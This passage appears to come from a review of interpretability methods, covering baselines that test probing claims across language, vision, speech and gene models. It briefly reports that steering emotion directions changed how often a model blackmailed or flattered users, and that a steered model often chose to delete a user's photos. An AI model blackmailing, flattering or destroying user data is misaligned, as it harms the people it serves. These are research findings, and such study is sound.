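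Another of Barenholtz's experiments found regional detail in Llama's hidden states that the ordinary probe barely uses. Barenholtz removed from the hidden states everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on what remained. Its overall R-squared was close to zero, as expected, but within countries its predictions correlated with the true latitude at 0.55 and the true longitude at 0.53. Also removing what static vectors predict beyond the country lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39, so much of the regional detail is not linearly available from averaged word vectors.

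Gurnee and Tegmark had anticipated that a model might have a separate yes-or-no feature for each country, and that a probe trained on coordinates could learn a location for each feature. The map would then be in the probe, not the model. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predictions landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did, so a random guess scores 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error for Llama-2-7B from 0.07 to 0.17. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a map, since features for larger regions could have the same effect.

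When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probe's training data, every representation failed. Llama's R-squared was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, so its predictions were worse than always guessing the average for the places left out. GloVe scored −0.52 and −0.89. This is a harsh test, because a probe trained without any American places must extrapolate far outside its training range to locate them. With whole periods of history left out, Llama scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors tested scored below zero. The language models' advantage here is small, but sorting people into centuries the probe was trained on cannot explain it.

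### How much the spelling gives away

Garg used a baseline that needs no corpus. It counts the runs of two to four characters in each name and learns from the original probe's training items. The table gives R-squared for all six of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets. It also gives the share of the gap between this spelling baseline's R-squared and the ceiling, which Garg cautiously set to 1, that the published probes recover.

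| Dataset | Spelling floor | Llama-2-7B / 70B | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.84 | 46% / 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 75% / 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 21% / 54% |

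For world places, a probe on spelling scores at least as high as one on averaged word vectors, the best of which reached 0.59. One reason is that about a quarter of the names included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The GloVe scores are therefore weak evidence for word associations in particular, since a probe can learn as much from the letters. The entity vectors' score of 0.79 is better evidence, because spelling and averaged word vectors both score well below it.

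The world map claim holds in a weaker form. Llama's hidden states make a place's location much easier to read than its name does, mostly at the level of countries. The probe scores don't support the claim about New York. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that sufficiently large models could form detailed maps of single cities, because the largest model did relatively well on New York. But that model's score of 0.36 lies within the 95% confidence interval of the spelling floor, and the smallest model's 0.22 lies below it. Borough names and numbers in the place names would explain scores like these. In Gurnee and Tegmark's test with one borough left out, the errors were between 0.43 and 0.47, close to the 0.5 of a random guess.

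Gurnee and Tegmark also have causal evidence, which none of these baselines can address. They looked for single neurons whose weights align with the probe's direction and changed those neurons' activity. In Llama-2-7B, fixing one "time neuron" at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book. Setting one "space neuron" to zero hurt predictions most in sentences such as one calling a town one of the oldest cities in "Europe". This shows that the model uses these neurons, but the Europe example is as consistent with a feature for a region as with one for a coordinate.

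### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in a straight line between it and another disc of the player's own colour. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves that named only the squares. They trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty from the transformer's hidden states. Nonlinear probes reached accuracies of 0.88 to 0.98, and linear probes reached 0.76 to 0.79. Li and colleagues took these results as evidence that Othello-GPT had developed a model of the board. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe did much better when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move.

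The moves determine the board completely, so the ceiling is exactly 1. The floor is how much a probe could get right without working out any flips. Garg built it from a record of whether anyone has played on each square, which player did, and how many moves ago. This record amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour.

| Labels | Floor without flips | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
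|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Always choosing the most common label scored 0.46. The linear black/white probe did worse than the floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks flips. Conditional probing with linear probes supports the same conclusion, since adding the hidden state to the record of placements lowered accuracy by 0.001. With the mine/theirs labels, adding the hidden state raised accuracy by 0.18, and the probe on the hidden state alone recovered 92% of the headroom.

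Both results come from the same network. They differ because a disc that counts as "mine" is black when black is about to move and white when white is. If the hidden state stores ownership, a probe for colour has to combine ownership with the turn. This is the same problem as deciding whether two random bits differ, which a linear probe cannot do. A nonlinear probe can, and Garg's recovered 45% of the headroom for the black/white labels.

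The floor therefore refutes the argument for the board model from linear black/white accuracy, because a probe can reach 0.74 without information about flips. The argument from linear mine/theirs accuracy stands, because 0.99 is far above what the placements alone allow. A floor that approximated some flips would be higher, as Garg notes, but it would have to include nearly all of them to explain 0.99. The front-end cannot supply the flips either, because a move's token identifies a square but not the discs the move flips. The network has to compute the flips from the sequence.

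### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent truth along a linear direction. Their probes separated true from false statements, and a probe trained on one set of statements often worked on another. Garg's floor for this claim uses the words and characters of each statement, without a language model.

On most of the datasets, the wording alone revealed little about whether a statement was true. The floor was close to 0.5 (chance) for statements about cities and companies, and between 0.6 and 0.7 for common claims and Spanish–English translations. But it reached 0.97 and 0.99 on two datasets that compare numbers. In a statement like "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", a high first number makes the statement likely to be true. A classifier can learn this from the number words, so a good probe score on either dataset is not evidence that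 the model represents truth.

Transfer between datasets is a better test, because a cue such as "eighty" is useless for judging a translation. Garg trained the floor on the two number datasets and tested it on the translations, and it scored 0.49. The published probes on Llama-2 13B and 70B, trained and tested in the same way, both scored 0.97. When trained on statements about cities and their negations and tested on negated translations, the floor scored 0.50 and the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99.

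The probe might be detecting words that often occur together, such as a city and its country, rather than truth. The n-gram floor does not test for this, and Garg did not run static embeddings on these statements. The negated statements count against this explanation, because adding "not" reverses a statement's truth but hardly changes its word associations. A probe that followed association alone would therefore get the negated translations wrong.

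But transfer fails when the training data come from a single dataset. After training only on "larger than" statements, the floor got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because a high first number makes those statements false. The published probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scored only 7%, which suggests that it too had learned a rule about the numbers. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 55%. The evidence for a truth direction therefore depends on training with contrasting statements, so that no cue in the wording matches truth across the whole training set.

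### Guessing who the user is

In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat. The probes' high accuracy seemed to show that the chatbot builds an internal representation of the user. Garg trained an n-gram classifier on the text of the same conversations.

| Attribute | Floor from the text | Published probe |
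|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 |

All four published scores lie within the floor's confidence interval. A second set of probes, which Chen and colleagues used to steer the model's answers, scored slightly below the floor.

This is because two language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, which put the attribute in the text by design. Some of the cues come from the model that wrote the conversation, not from the attribute. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. Because the floor leaves so little room for improvement, the published accuracies can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. Conversations that do not give the attribute away would be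 a better test. The floor does not affect the steering experiments, which are separate evidence.

### Emotion directions

For the claims about emotions, Barenholtz again used the average of static word vectors as the baseline, which tests for word association and not for the encoding. In the original study, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions. They computed a direction for each emotion by averaging the model's hidden states over the stories for that emotion and subtracting the average for the others. To capture the concept and not just the word, they forbade the model to use the emotion's name or its synonyms in the stories.

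Stories that follow the ban on naming the emotion still contain words related to it. In one story about desperation, for example, a man faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about twelve emotions that another model had written under the same instructions. Directions built from averaged word vectors classified 41% to 51% of new stories correctly, compared with 8% for random guessing. Using only the static vector of each emotion's name, with no stories to learn from, still classified 28% to 33% correctly.

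Barenholtz repeated the test on Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01, from around 0.80. Success on stories that never name the emotion is therefore not evidence against a vocabulary-based explanation.

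*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) examines another possible artefact, the author of the stories. It extracts emotion directions from two open models, using two sets of stories, one written by each model. In both models, the main axis of variation between emotions correlated with how pleasant they are, by up to 0.76 and 0.83. Changing the author controls for one writer's habits but not for word associations, since stories about grief will share vocabulary whoever writes them.

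A layer-0 baseline comes closer to testing the encoding alone. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the analysis of the 171 emotions on Gemma 2 27B, a model without chatbot training. It then built the same directions from the model's input embeddings, before any of the 46 layers had been applied.

| | Input embeddings | Layer 31 |
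|---|---|---|
| Similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Correlation of the first axis with pleasantness | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of the second axis with arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Arousal here means how intense or activated an emotion is, so rage is high and boredom is low. Much of the arrangement of emotions is already in the input embeddings. Their overall pattern of similarities between emotions matched that of layer 31 at 0.88, and the pattern hardly changed through the first twenty or so layers.

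Hollowell concludes that the network has to compute arousal itself. The measurement supports a narrower claim, because it compares arousal only with the second-largest axis of variation. In the first 27 layers, arousal aligned better with the first or third axis, and Hollowell cites earlier work that recovered human ratings of emotion from static word embeddings. The input embeddings may therefore contain more information about arousal than the 0.18 figure suggests, and the later layers may mainly make it more prominent. Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because the result held only with all 171 emotions and in the later layers.

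Sofroniew and colleagues have two kinds of evidence that averaged word vectors cannot explain. They used scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same, and they found that adding emotion directions to the hidden states changed how often the model blackmailed or flattered. Barenholtz thinks these are the most likely places to find evidence about the model itself.

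### A direction for pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a representation of pain in 25 open models. They wrote sentences about physical, social and other kinds of pain, each ending in "I feel:", and control sentences about fear, other negative emotions, harmless sensations and neutral events. The pain direction is the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, after some clean-up. On held-out sentences, it separated pain from the controls with an AUC between 0.91 and 1.00.

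Barenholtz got 0.85 to 0.88 from averaged word vectors, which also reproduced the pain direction's relationship to other negative states. In the language models, the pain and fear directions have a similarity of only 0.12 when the pain direction is built against all the controls, which include fear, but 0.58 when both are built against neutral sentences. With GloVe word vectors, the figures are 0.05 and 0.61. The low similarity to fear therefore reflects how the directions were built more than it reflects the model. However, the word vectors separated pain from intense positive experiences only weakly, with an AUC of about 0.7, and their pain direction overlapped less with sadness, at 0.10 to 0.19 compared with 0.38 in the language models.

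Tagliabue and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They ran four static embeddings and got nearly the same AUC as Barenholtz, but argued that separating two sets of sentences by meaning is easy. The pain direction also has properties that the word vectors lack.

| | 25 language models | Four static embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of pain directions from two sets of sentences | 0.61 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
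| Score for pain in the first person | 0.84 | 0.68 to 0.73 |
| Score for pain in the third person | −0.07 | 0.29 to 1.15 |
| Harm to the model minus suffering of the user | 1.03 | −0.44 to 0.30 |

The last row comes from 420 short conversations. In some the user insults the model or rejects its work, and in others the user is grieving, ill or otherwise suffering. The language models' pain direction responded to harm aimed at the model but not to the user's suffering, while the word vectors made little consistent distinction between the two. The wording alone does not explain this, because the response dropped sharply when Tagliabue and colleagues made users insult themselves instead, for example by changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot".

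This reply answers the word-association objection. An average of word vectors has no word order and cannot track who is harming whom, so the language models must be combining words in context. But the direction may not represent the model's own pain. Tagliabue and colleagues read the hidden state just before the model replies, and they accept that the direction could represent the pain of whoever is speaking.

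Their causal evidence is also mixed. They added the direction to the hidden states of a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model and let it choose between a button that deletes the user's photos and one that does nothing. It chose deletion 75% of the time, compared with 13% for a random direction and never without steering. But the steered model did not seek relief from the supposed pain, and on about half of the prompts in a related test, it named the harmful button both when asked which was better and when asked which was worse. Removing the direction barely changed responses to hostile users in 24 of the 25 models. Adding the direction can therefore disrupt a model's choices, but these experiments do not show that it normally functions as pain.

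### Attention between genes

Simple baselines can also test claims about attention weights. In scGPT and Geneformer, a similar model of single cells, these weights determine how much the model draws on one gene when it processes another. Biologists have taken a large weight as a sign that one gene regulates the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) checked this against experiments that suppress one gene at a time and record which other genes change activity.

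Geneformer's attention weights predicted which genes were affected by suppressing another gene with an AUC of 0.70, the same as the correlation between the two genes' activity. A gene's average activity, its variance, and the share of cells in which it goes undetected each did better, scoring between 0.81 and 0.88. These three statistics don't depend on which gene the experiment suppressed. They work because some genes are more likely to register a change in any experiment. In a test with almost 560,000 pairs of genes, the three together reached 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004.

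These statistics are closer to n-grams than to GloVe, since they come straight from the cells' data and involve no earlier training. They show that the input already accounts for attention's success at this task. In a second type of cell, the single-gene statistics reached 0.94 and attention again added practically nothing, although it had clearly beaten correlation there, by 0.75 to 0.66, which looked like evidence of regulation.

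Unlike most of the other re-analyses, Kendiukhov's includes a causal test. Kendiukhov switched off the 50 of Geneformer's 324 attention heads that best matched a database of known regulation. The prediction score barely changed, from 0.704 to 0.701, while switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. The supposed regulatory heads are therefore not especially important for this task.

Attention does reflect some known biology. In early layers it matches known interactions between proteins, with an AUC of 0.64, and in later layers it matches known regulation, with an AUC of 0.75. After adjusting for gene activity, between about a quarter and 97% of the match with regulation remains, depending on which of Kendiukhov's analyses is used. The audit lacks a positive control, meaning a known case of causal regulation that the method is shown to detect, so some of the negative results could come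 from the test rather than the models. The audit covers only particular components of the models, so it does not contradict Garg's findings about scGPT's hidden states.

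## Probing untrained networks that receive the same input

Even a network with random weights mixes neighbouring positions of its input and spreads the result over hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Either step can make a property easier to read, and a probe on the input alone misses this effect. The random-weight control measures it by repeating the analysis with the same encoded inputs and architecture but random weights. If the probe still succeeds, it does not need anything the network learned. Researchers have also applied the control to sparse autoencoders and to the image generator Stable Diffusion.

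### Four combinations of front-end and body

For a language model, "untrained" can describe the whole network or only the layers above the embedding table. The table trains along with those layers, so resetting all the weights to random values also erases any word associations stored in it. To separate these effects, a researcher can treat the embedding table (the front-end) and the layers above it (the body) as separate parts. Shuffling the table's rows scrambles the front-end, so that "museum" might get the vector that belonged to "seven". Every token still has its own vector, but similar words no longer have similar vectors.

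Either front-end can feed either a trained or a random body, which gives four combinations to compare.

| Probe score with | Minus probe score with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Real front-end, trained body | Real front-end, random body | What training the body adds |
| Real front-end, random body | Scrambled front-end, random body | What similarities between input vectors add without a trained body |
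| Real front-end, trained body | Scrambled front-end, trained body | How much a trained body gains from those similarities |
| Scrambled front-end, trained body | Scrambled front-end, random body | What the body can learn from token identity and order |

A trained body with a shuffled input encoder is the hardest combination to test fairly. Shuffling the encoder's table after training gives the body inputs it hasn't learned to process, so the score would collapse whether the property came from the encoder or the body. The researcher has to shuffle and freeze the table before training the body, which requires a full training run.

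Scrambling the vectors does not change the token boundaries. In the hypothetical experiment with numbers above 99, a probe could therefore still count digit tokens with a scrambled table and a body with random weights. Removing that shortcut requires a different tokenizer.

### Random sentence encoders

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) tested LSTMs with random weights on random word vectors. An LSTM is a network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running state. Their probes, which had one hidden layer, predicted each word's part of speech and its "supertag", one of 1,327 labels for how a word combines with its neighbours. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent when trained on all of the labelled sentences and on 1% of them.

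| | Part of speech, all / 1% | Supertag, all / 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Each word's most frequent tag | 89.9 / 81.8 | 71.6 / 62.3 |
| Untrained LSTM, first layer | 93.8 / 74.5 | 85.4 / 61.5 |
| Language model trained on 63 million sentences, best layer | 96.9 / 94.8 | 93.1 / 83.9 |

When the probes were trained on all the labels, the untrained network came within about 3 and 8 points of the trained one. With 1% of the labels, it did worse than guessing each word's most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was identifying nearby words from the untrained hidden states and memorising which combinations went with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a hidden state, and the untrained networks beat every trained one. Training had made the hidden states less useful for identifying nearby words but more useful for predicting grammar.

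The word vectors themselves show the same dependence on the number of labels. With all the labels, random and trained vectors both scored roughly 90% at predicting part of speech. With 1% of the labels, the random vectors scored 79% and the trained vectors scored 90%. A random-weight control is therefore more informative when the researcher repeats it with fewer labels.

In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) kept pretrained word vectors and randomized only the rest of the network. On ten sentence tasks, such as judging sentiment and detecting paraphrases, their best random encoders trailed InferSent, a network trained on labelled sentence pairs, by an average of 1.7 points. The random encoders beat SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, by 0.4 points, although SkipThought used older word vectors. Most of the performance on these tasks therefore came from the word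 vectors.

Trained encoders kept an advantage where word order mattered. In detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, averaged word vectors scored 50%, which is chance, and SkipThought scored 69%. But a random recurrent network scored 63%, more than InferSent's 57%, so some sensitivity to word order comes from the architecture.

### Why random networks score well

Multiplying by a random matrix barely changes the distances between inputs. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two input vectors, and let $W$ be a matrix with $d$ rows whose entries are independent normal values with mean zero and variance $1/d$. Then

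$$\mathbb E\,\|Wx - Wx'\|^2 = \|x - x'\|^2$$

and the squared distance typically departs from this average by a fraction of $\sqrt{2/d}$, or about 5% for 768 dimensions. If the front-end places two groups of inputs far apart, they mostly stay far apart after a random projection.

In a transformer, the input embedding also remains in the sum that forms each hidden state. Its share of the hidden state's variance depends on the size of the random weights. Suppose each layer adds two terms, each with $s^2$ times the embedding's variance and uncorrelated with the embedding and all other terms. After 24 layers, the embedding accounts for $1/(1+48s^2)$ of the variance, which is 68% if $s$ is 0.1 and 2% if $s$ is 1. Even a small share may be enough for a linear probe, which can put large weights on directions with little variance.

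Making an untrained network wider can also raise a probe's accuracy. Wieting and Kiela cite a 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover, which implies that a flat boundary is more likely to separate classes after a nonlinear map into many dimensions. In their experiments, just randomly projecting word vectors from 300 to 4,096 dimensions before pooling them raised accuracy at classifying questions from 81.5% to 88.8%. They therefore recommend a random baseline as wide as the trained network.

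Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a bound for predicting quantities from random features. If each of $k$ quantities is smooth enough for the kind of feature in use, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ some linear readout has an average squared error of at most $\epsilon$, provided that the number of features satisfies

$$d \ge \frac{k\,K^2 R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

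Here $K$ bounds the size of each feature and $R$ bounds the complexity of each quantity. With enough random features, a good linear readout therefore exists even in a network that has learned nothing, but a probe trained on few examples may not find it. In a simulation with two hidden quantities, a random network about 100 units wide already gave an R-squared of almost 1.

### Phonemes in speech models

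By 2020, several researchers had trained classifiers to identify phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, from the hidden states of speech models. One study concluded that every layer of its model encoded substantial knowledge of phonemes. None of these studies tested the classifier on an untrained copy of the model. *Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) included untrained copies of three models: a transformer and a recurrent network that transcribe speech, and a recurrent network that matches spoken captions to photographs. All three receive acoustic measurements computed by a fixed formula, so the trained and untrained versions of each network have exactly the same input.

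Chrupała and colleagues applied two methods of analysis to both single moments of speech and whole utterances. The first was a diagnostic classifier, which is an ordinary probe. The second was representational similarity analysis, which measures the correlation, across pairs of inputs, between how similar their phonemes are and how similar their hidden states are.

| | A single moment | A whole utterance |
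|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic classifier | Which phoneme is the speaker saying? | Which phonemes occur anywhere in the utterance? |
| Similarity analysis | Do moments with the same phoneme have similar hidden states? | Do utterances with similar phoneme sequences have similar pooled hidden states? |

For whole utterances, they took a plain or weighted average of the hidden states over time. To measure the similarity of two phoneme sequences, they divided the number of edits needed to turn one into the other by the length of the longer sequence, then subtracted the result from one.

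In the transformer, training made a large difference with every method except the similarity analysis of single moments, which gave low correlations throughout. In the network that matches captions to photographs, training barely changed the classifier's score for single moments at any layer. A researcher who had only the trained network's score could easily have credited training with phoneme information that the acoustic input and a random recurrent network already provide. With the whole-utterance methods, however, the trained network scored higher than the untrained one from the first recurrent layer onwards. The recurrent transcriber showed the same pattern.

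Chrupała and colleagues attribute the difference to how recurrent and transformer layers combine moments of the utterance. Even with random weights, a recurrent layer mixes each moment with the one before it. This gives the classifier some local context, and its score rises with depth. A random transformer layer mixes all moments at once, so the classifier's score stays flat.

Averaging a random recurrent network's hidden states over an utterance gives nearly zero, which leaves the probe little information. Part of the large gap between the trained and random networks on whole utterances therefore comes from this effect rather than from what the trained network learned about phonemes. Captions of similar photographs also share words, and hence sounds, which could produce a correlation even if the network did not encode phonemes. Chrupała and colleagues adjusted for the similarity of the photographs,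 and the top layers' hidden states still helped to predict the similarity of the phoneme sequences.

### Object positions in a vision model

Changing the probe's settings can more than halve the gap between trained and random networks. Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes, each with four people and two animals, once in an underwater style and once in a Western style. They trained linear probes to predict the objects' twelve position coordinates from one summary vector of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on images without labels.

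These were ridge regressions, which choose the weights $w$ to minimise

$$\sum (y - w^\top h)^2 + \alpha \|w\|^2$$

The second term penalises large weights. If every feature shrinks by a factor of $c$, the weights must grow by a factor of $c$ to give the same predictions, which multiplies the penalty by $c^2$. The trained network's features had 14 to 29 times the total variance of the random network's, so the same $\alpha$ restricted the random network's probe far more.

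| R-squared for position | Fixed penalty ($\alpha = 1$) | Penalty chosen by cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Random DINOv3 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.25 |

So more than half of the original gap came from the penalty. Most of the rest was for the animals, which are small. With the fixed penalty, the random network scored 0.41 for people and 0.17 for animals, while the pretrained network scored 0.89 for people and 0.87 for animals. A clear gap for animals remained after cross-validation.

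A linear probe on the raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, reached an R-squared of 0.995, higher than a probe on either the trained or the random network. Each object moves only within its own lane, so the brightness of particular pixels nearly determines its position. The comparison with random weights therefore shows that the trained DINOv3 preserves more of this information than the random network does when it condenses a picture into 768 numbers. It does not show that DINOv3 infers positions that were hard to read from the image. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, training gave no such advantage, and the R-squared was 0.95 with random weights and 0.93 with trained ones.

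Training a probe on one drawing style and testing it on the other is a harder test, because the pixel patterns change while the positions keep their meaning. When Kutluozen and colleagues did this, the probe's predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.46 for DINOv3 and 0.10 for the same network with random weights. For the vision encoder CLIP, the correlations were 0.34 with trained weights and 0.31 with random weights, so most of CLIP's transfer between styles may come from its architecture and the scenes.

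Kutluozen and colleagues also predicted the features from the positions. The positions explained 19% of the variance in the features of pretrained DINOv3 and 2% for the random version. This measure can also be misleading. On 3D Shapes, a set of pictures of single objects on plain backgrounds, the figures were 11% for the pretrained network and 67% for the random one. A few simple properties, such as colour and size, account for most of the variation in those pixels, and the features of a random network that stays close to its input vary in the same way.

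### Dimensions that vision models share

Researchers can also use random networks to test the claim that different models learn the same things. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they computed how similar its hidden states were for every pair of photographs, then summarised these similarities with 50 dimensions. A dimension might have high values for animals or for red things. They matched each model's dimensions one to one with those of every other model and scored the agreement from 0 to 1, after correcting for chance.

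| Compared with the trained models | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Other trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | 0.047 |
| Raw pixels (first 50 principal components) | 0.031 |
| Random noise | 0.030 |

The dimensions that trained models share are almost absent from the untrained networks and the pixels, so neither the architectures nor simple statistics of the images explain them. However, the untrained networks agreed with one another at 0.223, slightly more than the trained models did. Agreement between trained models is therefore evidence of learning only when they agree on dimensions that untrained networks lack.

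Among trained models, those with more widely shared dimensions were better at predicting the activity of neurons in a visual area of the macaque brain (a correlation of 0.74) and human judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out (0.76). Among untrained networks, the correlation with neural prediction was only 0.06, but the one with predicting human judgements was still 0.67, even though these networks predicted the judgements only slightly better than chance (35% correct against 33%). The link to human judgements may therefore partly reflect architecture and image statistics, while the link to neural activity appears to depend on training.

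### Finding an altered sentence

Some researchers study whether language models can report on their own internal states, an ability they call introspection. In one test, the model reads nine numbered sentences while the researcher adds a vector to the hidden states of one sentence's words. The model must then say which sentence was altered. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a linear probe could find the answer in the model's last hidden state. They used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers published its weights from every stage of training, and added a vector four times as long as a typical hidden state.

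| Stage of training | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Chance is 11.1%, and a probe trained on shuffled labels before the network's training began scored 11.3%. A random network already carries some information about which sentence changed. Early training makes this information very easy to read with a probe, long before the model can report it.

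In another experiment, Rubin and colleagues removed the instructions and the question, and used three random networks of the same design. With a vector eight times as long as a typical hidden state, a probe just after the list found the altered sentence 31.5% of the time. After another 256 tokens of neutral text, it still found the sentence 21.5% of the time. When they blocked attention from the altered words to later positions, the disturbance no longer reached those positions, so random attention was enough to carry it forward.

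The probes depended on the format of the text. Without retraining, they scored 20.6% to 28.9% on new numbered sentences, but only 11.1% to 12.2% when Rubin and colleagues removed the numbering. The numbering may have helped the probes tell the sentences apart. But removing it also shortened the text and moved every later token, so the changed positions could explain the drop equally well. Probes trained on unnumbered text might also have succeeded.

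These results weaken the case that a model that can locate a disturbance has a general ability to inspect its own computation, because the disturbance leaves an easily readable trace of its location even in random networks. They do not explain how the model comes to report that location. Training raised the accuracy of the model's own answers from chance to 89.6% but hardly changed the probe's accuracy, so it must have taught the model something about how to use the trace or how to answer the question.

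### What a comparison with random weights can support

A random network can lose information that is easy to read from its input, as random DINOv3 did with object positions, or make information easier to read, as random recurrent layers did with phonemes. The gap between trained and random networks therefore depends on both learning and how the architecture behaves with random weights. The comparison also needs a probe on the input itself, because a probe on the trained network can outperform one on the random network and still do worse than one on the pixels.

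The size of the initial weights matters for the same reason. Larger weights can add random terms that obscure the input embedding, while smaller ones can make the features so weak that a fixed probe penalty suppresses them. Rubin and colleagues tested only one way of drawing the weights in their experiment without a question, so their percentages may not hold for other initializations. One alternative is to shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Rescaling the features and choosing the probe's penalty separately for each network partly corrects for the effect of weight size. Repeating the control with several random networks shows how much the score varies by chance.

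A high probe score on an untrained network does not show that the trained network computes nothing. Zhang and Bowman's trained and untrained networks reached similar tagging scores in different ways. If both networks score 95%, the probe has little room to show a difference. A researcher can then train the probe on fewer labeled examples, test on a different kind of input, or use the untrained network's hidden state as the baseline in conditional probing.

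## Sparse autoencoders on random networks and token-level features

Researchers often take a long list of interpretable sparse autoencoder features as evidence that the network has learned the matching concepts. They can test this inference with the random-weight control too, by training the same kind of autoencoder on a random network and comparing the features.

### Pythia models with random weights

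In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of five versions of each model.

| Version | Embedding table | Layers above it | Does a token always get the same vector? |
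|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | Yes |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Trained | Random | Yes |
| Re-randomized throughout | Random | Random | Yes |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training | Yes |
| Noise control | Replaced by fresh noise at every occurrence | Trained | No |

In the re-randomized versions, each matrix's new weights have the same mean and variance as its trained weights. The step-0 version uses Pythia's initial weights, which can differ a good deal in magnitude from the trained weights.

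Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. They gave Llama 3.1 70B texts that activated a feature, and the model wrote a description of it. They then gave the model texts with some tokens marked, and it judged from the description alone whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The auto-interpretability score is the AUC of these judgements, so guessing gives 0.5.

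In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained version and the three random versions had overlapping scores, while the noise control scored near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored further below the trained one. Heap and colleagues found the same pattern with a simpler task, in which the language model only had to pick out the texts that contained an activating token, and when they trained the autoencoders on ten times as much text at two model sizes.

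The noise control keeps all the trained layers but breaks the fixed link between a token and its vector, and its scores are close to chance. The version with random weights throughout scores well because it keeps that link, even though it is untrained. A high score therefore requires a consistent vector for each token, but not training. Random layers preserve much of their input, so every "museum" leaves a similar trace in the hidden states, and an autoencoder can find a feature active on "museum" that a language model can easily describe.

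With fresh noise, the hidden states contain no information about the text, so no description of the text could predict them, and a near-chance score was inevitable. This result confirms that the scoring procedure does not give arbitrary descriptions high scores. It does not show that the trained layers are useless, because their input was unlike anything in their training.

The random versions were also closer to the trained model than the noise control was on standard measures of reconstruction. Re-randomized weights gave a closer match than step-0 weights, especially in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is an effect of weight size. In toy experiments, they found that passing even pure noise through a small random network can make it easier to reconstruct from a few features. Some of the sparsity that autoencoders find may therefore come from the architecture, although sparse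 features of noise would not be interpretable.

### How many tokens a feature responds to

The features in the random and trained models look different. In the fully random version of the largest model, one feature at layer 20 was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", in the company name "Stark Raving Solutions" and in "Tony Stark". Other features in random versions responded to "small", "tasks" or "papers". In the trained model, a feature at layer 8 was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

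Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens. Take the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and let $p_t$ be the share of the total activation that falls on token $t$. The entropy is

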